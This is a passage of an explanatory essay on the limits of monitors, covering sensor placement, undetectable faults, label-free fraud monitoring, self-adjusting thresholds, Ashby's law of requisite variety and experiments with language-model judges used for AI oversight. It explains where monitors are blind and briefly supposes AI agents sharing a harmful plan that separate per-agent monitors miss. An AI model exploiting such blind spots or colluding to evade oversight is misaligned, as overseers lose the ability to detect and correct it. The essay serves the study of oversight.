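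Choosing the fewest extra sensors then resembles the meter problem above, in which every invisible combination must lose at least one member. Mathematicians call this a hitting-set problem, and *Generic Detectability and Isolability of Topology Failures in Networked Linear Systems* (2020) reduces sensor placement in networks to it. Exact solutions are hard to compute for large systems. A greedy method repeatedly adds whichever sensor resolves the most remaining cases. For networks whose links can fail, *Detection and Isolation of Failures in Directed Networks of LTI Systems* (2014) proves that this method needs at most log L + 1 times the minimum number of sensors, where L is the number of links. For 100 links and a natural logarithm, that is 5.6 times the minimum. This worst-case bound doesn't predict how many sensors a typical network would need.

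Structural analysis ignores numerical values, so its conclusions hold for almost all values but can fail for particular ones that happen to cancel out. As with the greenhouse, more sensors don't always help. *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis Capabilities for Wind Turbine Hydraulic Pitch Systems* (2023) analyzes the hydraulics that set the angle of a turbine's blades and finds that extra sensors did not improve fault detection or location for the layout studied.

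### When the monitor knows how the system changes

A dynamic monitor has a model of how the system changes, so it can compare readings taken at different times. A system is observable if its readings over a period determine its state. Suppose a tank has a level gauge, and the monitor's model accounts for the water pumped in and out. If the tank leaks, the level falls faster than the model predicts. A static monitor with only this gauge would miss the leak, because each reading on its own could occur without one.

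Pasqualetti and colleagues show that in the 14-point power network, a dynamic monitor with an exact measurement of at least one voltage angle or generator rotor angle always detects the measurement errors that can escape a static check.

Some faults remain invisible even to a dynamic monitor with a perfect model. Suppose a water tank's level gauge has read 20 cm too high ever since monitoring began. Water entering or leaving the tank changes the true level and the reading by the same amount. A tank with an accurate gauge and 20 cm more water would give the same readings at every moment, so no decision rule can detect the error.

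The result changes if the tank drains faster when it is fuller. Suppose the level obeys dh/dt = q − 0.5h, with time in hours and a constant inflow q that would raise an undrained tank by 1 metre an hour. A healthy tank settles at 2 metres. A gauge that always reads 20 cm too high settles at 2.2 metres, so the monitor can detect the error. Only an error that shrinks in proportion to e^(−0.5t) stays hidden, because the difference between two healthy tanks with different starting levels shrinks in the same way. An error that starts at 20 cm would have to fall to about 1 cm in six hours.

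These tanks illustrate a general theorem. Write a linear system as dx/dt = Ax + Bu and y = Cx + Du, where the unknown signal u represents the faults. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that an undetectable fault signal exists exactly when there are a number s, a vector g and a nonzero vector x for which:

(sI − A)x = Bg and Cx + Dg = 0

Here I is the identity matrix, and such a number s is called an invariant zero. In the first equation, the fault and the change in the state both vary over time as e^(st). In the second, their effects on every sensor cancel. The hidden error lasts indefinitely in the pumped tank with a faulty gauge, where s = 0, but fades in the draining tank, where s = −0.5. If s is positive, the system could move further and further from its proper state while all its readings looked normal.

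An operator may care about one quantity rather than the whole state. *Strong Functional Observability and Strong Functional Detectability* (2026) studies when readings reveal such a quantity despite unknown inputs. The stronger condition requires the quantity to be zero whenever the measured outputs are zero, while the weaker one requires only that it approach zero over time. Zero outputs matter because, in a linear system, two histories with identical readings differ by a history whose readings are all zero. If the quantity must be zero in that history, it has the same value in both original histories. With a faulty gauge, the level of the draining tank meets only the weaker condition, and the level of the pumped tank meets neither.

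A deliberate test signal, such as pumping in an extra 100 litres, can't expose the faults in the theorem. In a linear system the extra water adds the same amount to the readings of the faulty tank and of its healthy double, so the readings still match. A test signal can reveal other faults. For example, a gauge frozen at its last value looks normal as long as the level is steady, but the extra 100 litres would expose it because its reading wouldn't change.

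All these limits apply to a stated set of signals. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detector using a residual on the control inputs detected tampering better than one using a residual on the outputs.

### Faults in sequences of events

Many systems, such as lifts, communication protocols and computer programs, move between distinct states and produce a log of events. In 1995, Sampath and colleagues introduced what became the standard definition of when such a log can reveal a fault. As stated in *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (Cassez, 2010), a system is diagnosable if an observer can always detect a fault within some fixed number of steps, without ever raising a false alarm. This is impossible if, however long the observer waits, some faulty run still looks the same as some fault-free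 run.

The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) give four small example systems. Each can be pictured as a device that sends the message "working" at every step while it is healthy. The fault itself produces no message, and the devices differ only in what they send when the fault occurs and afterwards.

| Device | Messages from the moment of the fault | Can an observer detect the fault? |
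|---|---|---|
| A | "working" twice, then "restart" forever | yes, two steps later |
| B | "working" forever | no |
| C | nothing for one step, then "working" forever | yes, if the observer knows that a message was due |
| D | "working" for an arbitrary time, then "restart" forever | yes, but with no fixed deadline |

Device B has a healthy path and a faulty path, and both log "working" at every step forever, so keeping the log for longer doesn't reveal the fault. Device C's fault is detectable only from a gap between messages. If the log doesn't record the step at which each message arrived, the monitor can't see the gap and can't detect the fault, as with device B.

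Device D is diagnosable under Bollig's definition, because the observer eventually learns of every fault, but not under Cassez's, because no single deadline for detection works for every run. Cassez's definition seems more useful for a safety system, since an alarm that may come a year late offers little protection.

For systems with finitely many states, a designer can test diagnosability before building a monitor. The test runs two copies of the system side by side, one with a fault and one without, and allows only moves that keep their logs identical. If the pair can continue forever, the system is not diagnosable. Because the number of states is finite, such a pair must eventually return to an earlier combination of states. *Diagnosability of Fuzzy Discrete Event Systems* describes this repetition as two matching cycles, one with the fault label and one without.

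According to Cassez, this test takes time polynomial in the size of the system, but the monitor can be exponentially large. A designer may therefore learn that a suitable monitor exists and still be unable to build it.

The usual theory also assumes that the system never stops, as *Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems* (2023) does. If a device could halt immediately after a fault, a monitor that counts events would wait forever for the next one, so it would need a clock to detect the halt.

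### When the outcomes are missing

Banks and lenders often use statistical models to predict fraud or default, but may wait months to learn what happened. In the meantime, they can monitor the model's predictions and its inputs, such as the amounts and locations of purchases. This monitoring can detect a failure only if the failure changes the inputs.

Suppose that 30% of purchases exceed $200, and that the share of these that are fraudulent rises from 2% to 10% while the distribution of the model's inputs stays the same. Anything calculated from the inputs, including the model's fraud scores and stated confidence, then keeps the same distribution too. Statisticians call a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes concept drift, and no function of the inputs can reveal it when their distribution stays fixed.

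Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested this with a public set of 590,540 online transactions. The first 30 days served as a reference for a simple fraud model, and five 30-day monitoring windows followed. The monitors tracked 52 input features and the model's score distribution and uncertainty. In one scenario, Solozobov relabelled more and more fraudulent transactions as legitimate without changing their features. The recorded fraud rate fell from 3.6% in the first window to 0.2% in the fifth, and the monitors detected nothing in any window. By the last window, the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.008, compared with 0.142 without the relabelling. When Solozobov instead added noise to three of the features, the monitors detected the change in all five windows.

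The zero was certain in advance because the relabelling didn't change any monitored number. The experiment therefore confirms that the software behaves as the mathematics predicts, but it can't show how often real fraud changes without affecting any recorded feature. The relabelling changed both the overall share of fraud and its link to the inputs. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) repeats the exercise with 1.37 million loans and again finds a change of exactly zero in every measure that didn't use outcomes. The paper describes this result as a structural verification, which seems right.

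One of the proposed methods for tracking concept drift without outcomes, which Solozobov discusses, counts how many cases fall close to the model's dividing line between fraudulent and legitimate purchases. This can work when fraudsters also shift their purchases toward that line. But the count depends only on the inputs, so it can't change if their distribution stays the same. The practical disagreement is about how often a harmful change leaves the input distribution unchanged, and only data with known outcomes can settle that.

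### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Normal conditions often drift as machines wear and seasons change, so a fixed threshold may start to produce constant false alarms. Many monitors therefore adjust their thresholds to keep the alarm rate near a target. In *The Price of Self-Calibration*, an August 2026 preprint, Atarmla works out how this adjustment affects the detection of slow faults.

The monitor receives one score at each step and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. It then increases the threshold by η(1 − α) after an alarm and lowers it by ηα otherwise, where α is the target alarm rate and η sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the threshold rises by 0.045 after an alarm and falls by 0.005 after a step without one. These changes balance when 10% of steps produce an alarm.

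Now suppose a fault raises the score by a further c at every step. To keep up, the threshold must also rise by c per step on average. If p is the share of steps with an alarm, then:

0.045p − 0.005(1 − p) = c, so p = 0.1 + c/0.05

In general, the long-run alarm rate is p = α + c/η, which doesn't depend on the accumulated size of the fault. If the fault grows by c = 0.001 standard deviations of the score's normal noise per step, it reaches 8 standard deviations after 8,000 steps and 80 after 80,000, but the long-run alarm rate stays at 12%.

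| Increase per step (c) | Long-run alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 12% |
| 0.008 | 26% |
| 0.040 | 90% |
| 0.045 or more | 100% |

The last row is the boundary c = η(1 − α), which is the most the threshold can rise in one step (here, 0.045). If a fault grows faster than this, the monitor eventually raises an alarm at practically every step. Below the boundary, the threshold keeps up with the fault indefinitely. Atarmla's simulations reproduced these rates.

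The boundary marks where the threshold stops tracking the fault, not where a person could first notice it. A rise in the alarm rate from 10% to 90% would be obvious to anyone who plotted it. Even a small rise can be detectable, because this mechanism keeps the normal alarm rate unusually steady. In a second test, Atarmla measured the rate over windows of 800 steps. A detector that accounted for this steadiness found a rise of 1.2 percentage points in all 40 simulated runs, whereas one that used the textbook formula for random variation found it in none. Much of this blindness is therefore not inherent. An operator could also keep a copy of the original threshold and compare it with the current one.

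By contrast, if a sudden fault makes the score jump by 4 standard deviations and stay there, the monitor produces about 4/0.05 = 80 extra alarms in total. It then returns to its target alarm rate of 10%, even though the fault is still present.

Atarmla also proves a stricter limit that applies to every decision rule. Suppose a monitor must treat any drift of up to 0.1 °C a month, in either direction, as normal, and must keep its chance of a false alarm below some level for all such drifts. A fault that adds 0.2 °C a month can coincide with a normal drift of −0.1 °C a month, giving a total of +0.1 °C a month. That is also a normal drift, so the monitor can't raise an alarm more often than it does for a healthy system with the same drift. In the worst case, faults that grow at up to twice the tolerated rate are therefore invisible, however large they become.

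The argument depends on the fault and the drift acting in opposite directions, so a monitor may do better if this rarely happens. An engineer can also limit the total drift that counts as normal. If the limit is 5 °C in either direction, the argument applies only to faults of up to 10 °C.

### Wrong models and missing variables

Each of these proofs applies to a model of a system, and the real system may differ from the model. Suppose the plans omit a bypass that leaves pipe 1 before its meter and joins pipe 2 after its meter. All three meters work and r is zero, but some of the water goes uncounted. Similarly, anyone who analyzed the Hubble mirror test assuming a perfect template would have concluded that every error in the mirror was detectable.

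A model can also leave out the variable that fails. For example, the water in all three pipes could be contaminated while every flow is correct. The junction's equations have no variable for contamination, so the theorems don't classify it as visible or invisible. Once someone adds water quality to the state, it is obvious that flow meters don't measure it, but the theorems can't be used to discover that it was missing.

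Errors in the model can also make a proof of invisibility too pessimistic. The constant gauge error in the pumped tank stays hidden only if the pumps move exactly the same amount of water at every level. Real pumps may move slightly less water when the tank is low, which would leave a trace in the readings, though perhaps one too faint to use. Bollig describes a related problem with deliberately simplified models. They may include sequences of events that can never happen, and a fault might appear undetectable only because it matches one of these.

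Some systems, including large neural networks, have no reliable model to analyse. Without one, an investigator cannot prove that a monitor detects every fault of a given kind, because the proof would have to rule out every pair of healthy and failing runs that produce the same monitor readings. Finding one such pair is enough to show that the monitor can miss a fault.

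## What does the law of requisite variety say about monitors?

The theorems above require a description of the system as equations or a list of states. The law of requisite variety is much more general and requires only a count of states. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, set it out in 1956. Variety is his term for the number of distinguishable states something can have. He often gives it as a logarithm, so 8 states amount to 3 bits.

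The law concerns regulators, which act to keep chosen variables within acceptable bounds. A monitor only reports, though a regulator may use those reports to choose its actions. The law therefore limits monitors indirectly, and the limit is weaker than one would expect from simply counting states.

### Disturbances, responses and outcomes

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, presents regulation as a game. One player, D, stands for the disturbance and picks a row of a table. The regulator, R, sees the row and picks a column. The cell where they meet gives the outcome. His first table has three rows and three columns:

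| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

If R wants outcome *a* every time, it must answer row 1 with β, row 2 with α and row 3 with γ. If column α contained only *a*, R could pick α every time without looking at the row. Ashby excludes such games by requiring that no column repeat an outcome. To keep the outcome constant, R must then change its response whenever D changes rows.

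Under this condition, the limit follows from a short counting argument. Suppose there are 8 disturbances and 4 responses. Each column contains a given outcome at most once, so R can produce that outcome in at most 4 rows. Covering all 8 rows therefore takes at least 8/4 = 2 outcomes. With varieties in bits, the division becomes a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

Here that is 3 − 2 = 1 bit, or two outcomes.

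Suppose a room without heating would be between 0 and 7 degrees too cold, in whole degrees, and its heater can add 0, 2, 4 or 6 degrees. At any one setting, different shortfalls leave the room at different temperatures, so the table meets Ashby's condition. At best, the heater can leave the room either on target or 1 degree too cold. It needs 8 settings to hit the target every time.

Some disturbances don't need separate responses. Ashby therefore extends the law to tables in which each outcome appears up to k times in a column, which lowers the bound by log k. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page from the Principia Cybernetica project, writes this allowance as K and attributes it to buffering. Ashby compares this passive protection to a tortoise's shell, and active regulation to a fencer who parries each thrust. If thick walls made every two neighbouring shortfalls feel the same indoors,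 k would be 2 and the bound would fall to 3 − 1 − 2 = 0 bits, so four settings could be enough.

### How much the regulator knows

The game assumes that R sees D's exact move. Suppose instead that the heater receives only one bit, indicating whether the shortfall is at most 3 degrees or at least 4. It must use the same setting for shortfalls of 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the room can end up at any of four temperatures. At least four outcomes remain however many settings the heater has.

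| What the heater receives | Settings available | Fewest possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | any number | 8 |
| one bit | 4 | 4 |
| one bit | 1,000 | 4 |
| the exact shortfall | 4 | 2 |
| the exact shortfall | 8 | 1 |

Ashby also proves a version of the law using Shannon's entropy, H, which measures uncertainty in bits and takes account of how often each state occurs. In modern notation, it amounts to:

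H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − I(disturbance; response)

The last term is the mutual information, the number of bits the response carries about the disturbance. A heater that picks its settings at random has plenty of variety, but the mutual information is zero, so it removes none of the uncertainty. Ashby concludes in section 11/11 that a regulator's capacity can't exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. He relates this to Shannon's theorem that a correction channel can remove no more noise from a message than the amount of information the channel carries.

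If a regulator gets all its information from a monitor, the monitor's observation map φ is part of the regulator's information channel, and nothing downstream can recover a distinction that φ discards. Ashby gives several examples of restricted senses, including a driver behind a rain-covered windscreen and animals that can't see ultraviolet light. His example of a railway signalman in fog is closest to the failures described in earlier sections. The signalman knows there is fog, but he can't tell where the trains are.

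### Sensing the cause or the error

The thermostat in a heated water bath can't detect that someone is about to put a cold flask into the water, so it responds only when the water starts to cool. Ashby calls this kind of regulator error-controlled, and in section 12/5 he shows that it can't be perfect. If it held the temperature exactly constant, its thermometer would give the same reading whatever happened outside, and the regulator would have no information to act on. Imperfect regulation is often good enough, because small errors can give the regulator the information it needs to prevent large ones.

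A cause-controlled regulator detects the disturbance itself. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, argue that such a regulator can in principle be perfect. They compare two ways a cow keeps warm. If its blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. In an ice-cold wind, nerves in the skin trigger this response before the blood has cooled.

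The same distinction affects how early a monitor can give warning, because one that checks only outcomes can't raise an alarm until an outcome has started to go wrong. That may leave plenty of time if a tank is leaking slowly, but not if a bank has just sent a customer's savings to a fraudster.

The law also affects where to put a sensor. Ashby compares the temperature records of two water baths and prefers the bath whose record reveals less about the disturbances, because its regulator has blocked their effects. A well-regulated variable is therefore a poor place to look for a fault. If someone leaves a window open in winter, a good thermostat will hold the room at 20 °C while the boiler runs for longer and longer. A monitor of the room's temperature detects nothing until the boiler reaches its limit, but a monitor of the boiler's running time can detect the open window on the first day.

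### Must a good regulator contain a model?

Conant and Ashby's title makes a stronger claim, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. Their theorem is narrower. They define success as minimizing the entropy of the outcomes, and they prove that the simplest regulator that achieves this is a mapping from the system's states to responses, so it always gives the same response to the same state.

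The proof uses the fact that entropy falls as two probabilities become more uneven. Suppose that in a certain state, a regulator sometimes chooses a response that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. Overall, A occurs 60% of the time and B occurs 40%, so the entropy is 0.97 bits. If the regulator chose the response that leads to A more often in that state, the shares might become 70% and 30%, with an entropy of 0.88 bits. The original regulator was therefore not optimal. An optimal regulator can still alternate between responses that lead to the same outcome, but this adds needless complexity. The simplest optimal regulator therefore has one fixed response for each state.

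In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) calls the title and summary of the original good regulator paper perhaps the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. He objects that "model" there means only that the response is a function of the state, so a device that copies its input to its output would qualify. He also objects that the proof assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, which is not true of a regulator that depends on a partial monitor.

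Low entropy is also a strange definition of success. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, repeats an example of a thermostat that almost always heats a room to 350°F and counts as a good regulator because the outcome is highly predictable. In the comments on Harwood's post, Richard Kennaway objects that the theorem doesn't cover ordinary thermostats, because they sense the temperature they control and not the weather that disturbs it. Conant and Ashby had claimed that it covers both arrangements. Other commenters suggest dividing the feedback loop into short time steps, so that each reading affects only later actions. Kennaway replies that precise temperature controllers work by reacting to the measured error, without any model of the weather or the walls.

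Several researchers have tried to defend the idea in the title. Wentworth first drops the assumption of perfect knowledge. The simplest optimal regulator's response then depends only on how probable each state is, given the regulator's readings. He next considers a regulator that must store information before it knows which task it will face. If it stores no more than it needs, and the tasks are varied enough that every difference in those probabilities could matter, it must store the probabilities themselves. The stored probabilities are a model in a more ordinary sense, but this result requires much stronger assumptions than the 1970 theorem.

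In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that artificial life has produced many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They offer a different theorem, in which the model belongs to an observer's interpretation of the agent. Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity* also reassesses the 1970 paper, using later work on nonlinear dynamics and information theory.

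### What a monitor must distinguish

The part of the theorem that matters for monitors is that a regulator may give two states the same response if the difference between them doesn't affect the outcome. This part doesn't depend on the word "model". *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) applies the idea to judges, language models that evaluate the output of other models. A judge may treat two situations alike only if they deserve the same verdict.

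In the notation used for monitors above, let v(s) be the correct verdict for state s. Some decision rule g gives the correct verdict in every state exactly when:

φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) implies v(s₁) = v(s₂)

If the condition holds, g can give the one correct verdict for each observation. Otherwise, g must be wrong about at least one state. For a monitor with only two verdicts, the condition means that its blind set is empty.

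A monitor can therefore detect a failure with much less information than it takes to correct one. In the greenhouse with 16 possible states, an alarm needs only one bit, for whether all four devices work. A technician who has to repair exactly the broken devices needs to distinguish all 16 states, which takes 4 bits.

Sometimes one bit is also enough to act on. Suppose a circular saw stops whenever something interrupts a beam of light in front of the blade. A hand may get too close in 1,000 ways, and the saw can only run or stop. Stopping has the same result in all 1,000 cases, so Ashby's bound, which would give at least 500 different outcomes, doesn't apply. It requires that no column of the table contain a repeated outcome. Allowing for the repeats, with k = 1,000, lowers the bound so far that it no longer restricts the outcomes.

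Stopping a saw in response to every fault works only because a stationary saw is safe. An aircraft in flight can't deal with every fault by shutting down its engines, so its crew needs different responses to different faults and enough information to choose between them.

### What the count leaves out

Ashby's law counts states regardless of which variables they describe. A gauge that distinguishes eight water levels supplies 3 bits, but none of them shows whether the water is contaminated. A test strip that changes colour supplies at most one bit, yet it may detect contamination that the gauge misses.

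One of Ashby's exercises shows how total capacity can be misleading. An insect's optic nerve has 100 fibres, each of which can carry 20 bits per second. Ashby asks whether this is enough for ten dangers, each of which may be present or absent in a given second. The nerve can carry 2,000 bits per second and the dangers amount to only 10, so by this count it has 200 times the capacity it needs. But if one of the dangers is a poison that looks exactly like food, none of that capacity helps the insect detect it.

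The count also doesn't measure how hard it is to obtain the right bit. The question "Is this program correct?" has a one-bit answer, but no sensor measures correctness directly, and a monitor may have to process a large amount of information to produce that answer.

### Is the law a tautology?

Ashby concedes much of this charge. He writes that the law "owes nothing to experiment" because it concerns which arrangements of letters in a table are possible. He considers its simplest form hardly worth stating. For instance, a press photographer who must deal with twenty different combinations of light and distance obviously needs a camera with at least twenty settings.

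The definition of variety can make the law look even less informative. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2022) counts only those states of the environment that require different responses. The law then reduces to the pigeonhole principle, which says that if eight letters go into four boxes, some box must get more than one. The definition also makes any result easy to explain afterwards, because a regulator that fails can be said to have lacked variety, and one that succeeds with only a few responses can be said to have faced disturbances that mostly didn't need separate ones.

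In reply, the online notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* describes the law as a very simple theorem with profound consequences. A theorem can be useful without being surprising. For example, the owner of the heater that receives only one bit can know before buying a heater with more settings that it won't help. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam similarly say that their own measures can prove that a system is unable to cope with its environment, but never that it is able to. The charge of tautology therefore seems fair against after-the-fact explanations of a failure, but it is weaker against a designer who lists the disturbances and the responses they require in advance.

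Without such a list, the law can produce strange conclusions. Ashby used it to calculate that Hitler's control over Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more", which omits everyone who carried out Hitler's orders. He added that only the future could test whether his conclusion was true.

Stafford Beer, a British management theorist whom the notebook page lists among the people Ashby influenced, gave this problem more attention. A manager can't directly match the variety of a whole company, so Beer proposed attenuating the variety that reaches the manager, for example by reporting only exceptions, and amplifying the manager's own variety, for example by delegating decisions. Limiting what departments may do would also reduce the variety the manager has to deal with.

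Every monitor's observation map is an attenuator in Beer's sense. It can safely merge states that deserve the same verdict, but merging healthy states with failing ones creates a blind set. A daily report that lists only exceptions helps a manager as long as whoever defined "exception" anticipated the failure that occurs. Beer's approach makes the law more practical, but a designer still has to know which distinctions matter.

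A single count of variety also ignores how the parts of a regulator act together. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam address this by comparing a system with its environment at every scale, where a larger scale involves more parts acting together. Two thermostats that switch on and off independently have 2 bits of variety at the scale of one room and none at the scale of two rooms. If they always switch together, they have 1 bit at each scale. The total across the two scales is 2 bits either way, so better coordination reduces variety at the smaller scale.

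If two rooms always need heat at the same time, the environment has two states, while two independent thermostats have four, so Ashby's original count does not rule them out. The multi-scale version rules them out because the environment has 1 bit at the scale of both rooms and the thermostats have none. Separate monitors, one for each AI agent, could be inadequate for the same reason if the agents shared a harmful plan and the right response was to stop them all at once.

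The multi-scale law is still only a necessary condition. Thermostats that always switch together might switch on when both rooms are too hot.

### Language models as judges

Kumar and colleagues tested how much a judge's verdicts depend on the information it is given. In one example, a user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. An AI assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to answer. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When the same judge was also given the passages, it pointed out that one gave a price range per square foot.

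A larger test used 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a source document. Three judges assessed every claim, once with the document and once without it. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it does not flag. Guessing gives 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them.

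Without the document, the most expensive judge scored about the same as the cheapest, although it cost 10 to 17 times as much. That fits the argument that no decision rule can recover a distinction that φ has discarded. It doesn't prove that no judge could score above 0.587, because three judges cover only a narrow range of ability. These scores were slightly better than chance, probably because judges know some facts from training and false claims sometimes sound odd.

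A monitor that lacks information can raise false alarms as well as miss failures. On a set of news summaries, a judge without the articles found 93% of the sentences with errors but also flagged 80% of the correct ones. With the articles, it found 84% of the errors and flagged only 31% of the correct sentences. The greenhouse monitor with two sensors had a similar tradeoff between misses and false alarms.

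Extra material sometimes made the judge perform worse. In a set of answers to questions, giving the judge a source that belonged to a different question raised its false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Giving the judge of news summaries a good human-written summary along with the article lowered its balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618. The judge seems to have treated the human summary as the standard and flagged true sentences that the summary omitted. A reference answer did help on questions with a single correct answer.

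More information never makes an ideal decision rule worse, because the rule can ignore anything irrelevant. These judges were not ideal, so the information they received affected how they reasoned as well as what they could detect.

A judge may also need only part of the source. When the judge received only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, it found 91% of the errors, compared with 93% when it received everything. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, enough to miss the preset target. Selecting sentences in this way is attenuation of the kind Beer recommended, but it works only if the method picks the right ones. When the judge received everything except the three closest sentences, its false alarms nearly tripled.

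### Acting on a blind judge's reports

Kumar and colleagues then used the judges as parts of regulators. A model produced an answer, a judge reported its faults, and the model revised the answer. The researchers used a program or an answer key, not another judge, to check whether the revision was an improvement. In one task, the model had to follow instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a length limit, and the "blind" judge saw the response but not the instructions.

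| Basis for one round of revision | Instruction requirements met | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| judge with the missing material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| automatic checker | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On the instruction task, acting on the blind judge's reports reduced the share of requirements met from 84% to 70%. The revisions fixed 90 requirements and broke 331. Simply telling the model to revise fixed 98 and broke 56. In a smaller three-round test with the blind judge, the share fell in every round, from 85% to 68% overall.

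A judge without access to the instructions is an extreme case. In a more realistic test, the judge had the user's request but not the format and length requirements, as if these were in a hidden system prompt. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 percentage points. The question-answering task was also realistic, since the judge had the question and lacked only the source. There, the judge's reports did about as much harm as a bare instruction to revise, so most of the loss may have come from revision itself. On arithmetic, the bare instruction was by far the most harmful. The claim that blind feedback is worse than none therefore clearly holds for only one of the three tasks.

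The amount of information in a report did not predict how useful it was. On a subset of 300 responses, a score from 1 to 5, which carries at most 2.3 bits, improved the result by 3.6 percentage points. A list of the requirements the judge thought the response had broken can carry much more information, but it improved the result by only 1.3 points because many of its entries were wrong. An accurate list from the checker improved the result by 7.4 points.

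The researchers recorded 83 specific predictions before running the experiments and tested 81 of them. Only 32 met the standard they had set, although 50 went in the expected direction. Most of the quantitative predictions they derived from the theory failed. For example, they expected several measures of information to predict which items a judge would get wrong, with correlations of at least 0.15 to 0.30, but found correlations between −0.10 and 0.02.

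Kumar and colleagues report these failures openly and advise readers to rely on the measurements more than on the theory. But they kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't verify their dates. All three authors are affiliated with Hosho, apparently an AI evaluation company, which may have a commercial interest in the results. Some figures depend on a language model that decided whether a judge's complaint matched a known error. In one dataset, the source no longer increased the share of errors judges found under a stricter matching method. The test on 1,100 claims and the instruction task avoid this problem, so they are more reliable evidence.

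### From the law to AI oversight

Kumar and colleagues point out that a language model can produce an unlimited range of outputs, more than any evaluator could match one by one. But an evaluator that can reject an answer produces the same outcome for every answer it rejects, however many bad answers there are, so Ashby's law doesn't rule out people or weaker models overseeing a powerful AI system. The law is more restrictive if the overseer has to correct each fault differently, or if rejecting an answer or stopping the system is itself harmful.

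Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator can reduce the variety it must handle. In their framework, a clear list of requirements does this by limiting what counts as a defect, and the source supplies the information needed to check what remains. One of their experiments supports these separate roles. For the language-model judge, access to the source accounted for the whole increase in errors found, while the requirements produced the largest reduction in false alarms. However, they arrived at this analysis after a broader prediction had failed, so it needs a new test.

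Their main theoretical comparison, between a judge that is given only an answer and an error-controlled regulator, is less convincing. Ashby's thermostat senses the error because it measures the water temperature that it is supposed to control. If an answer contradicts its source, the error lies in the relation between the two, so a judge without the source can't sense it. Such a judge is more like the signalman in the fog than the thermostat. An error-controlled regulator can often work well by correcting small errors early, but this judge may never detect the error, however large it grows.

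The same problem arises when people apply the Conant–Ashby theorem to governments. In the discussion below Harwood's post, an AI governance researcher suggests, as an exercise, that European regulators can't meet the theorem's assumption of perfect knowledge because they can't observe the full state of AI development. Some unpredictability in the outcomes is then unavoidable unless the regulators learn more. The point about missing information is reasonable, but the theorem measures only how unpredictable the outcomes are. Regulators can't use it to determine whether those outcomes are acceptable or which facts they most need to learn.

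Kumar and colleagues also propose that an evaluator should distinguish whatever matters for the verdict, update its model when the system changes, and measure how far that model has drifted from the system. Their experiments address only the first requirement. They did not test updating in response to announced changes, and they could use their early measures of drift to rank broad experimental conditions but barely to predict whether an individual answer was correct.

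## Why do failures gather in the variables that nobody checks?

A monitor can miss a growing share of failures even if nobody changes it. One cause is selection. People repair the failures that the monitor detects, so more and more of the remaining failures are ones it can't detect. Another cause is optimisation. When people are rewarded for improving the measured variables, they put less effort into the unmeasured ones. Unlike selection, this can create new failures that the monitor misses.

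### What repair leaves behind

Suppose a program contains 100 faults. Its tests can reveal 80 of them but not the other 20. Each round of testing reveals half of the detectable faults that remain, and programmers repair those.

| Round | Faults repaired | Revealable faults left | Hidden faults left | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 33% |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
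| 3 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 67% |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 80% |

The program improves throughout, but the share of remaining faults that the tests can reveal falls from 80% at the start to 20% at the end. The tests also overstate the improvement. Between the first and fourth rounds, the number of faults they expose falls by 88%, while the number left afterwards falls by only 58%, from 60 to 25.

Beizer (1990), in *Software Testing Techniques*, calls this the pesticide paradox: every method of finding bugs leaves "a residue of subtler bugs" that it can't catch. Programmers also introduce new faults as they work. If each round adds four revealable faults and one hidden one, the revealable faults level off at 8, but the hidden ones accumulate to 40 after 20 rounds, or 83% of the total.

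Selection is weaker if hidden faults are found or removed in other ways. Users may report them, as they did with Anthropic's routing bug, or programmers may remove some by accident when they rewrite a whole module to fix one visible error.

### Paying for what can be measured

Nobody in that example was trying to pass the tests. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) study what happens when someone has a reason to try. They begin with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and other things the tests didn't measure.

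In the economists' model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and an employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus in proportion to measured results. People don't dislike all work, so they put in some effort even without a bonus. Suppose a test measures basic skills exactly and doesn't measure thinking skills at all. If the teacher does some of both kinds of teaching, the best bonus for each unit of tested teaching is:

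bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)

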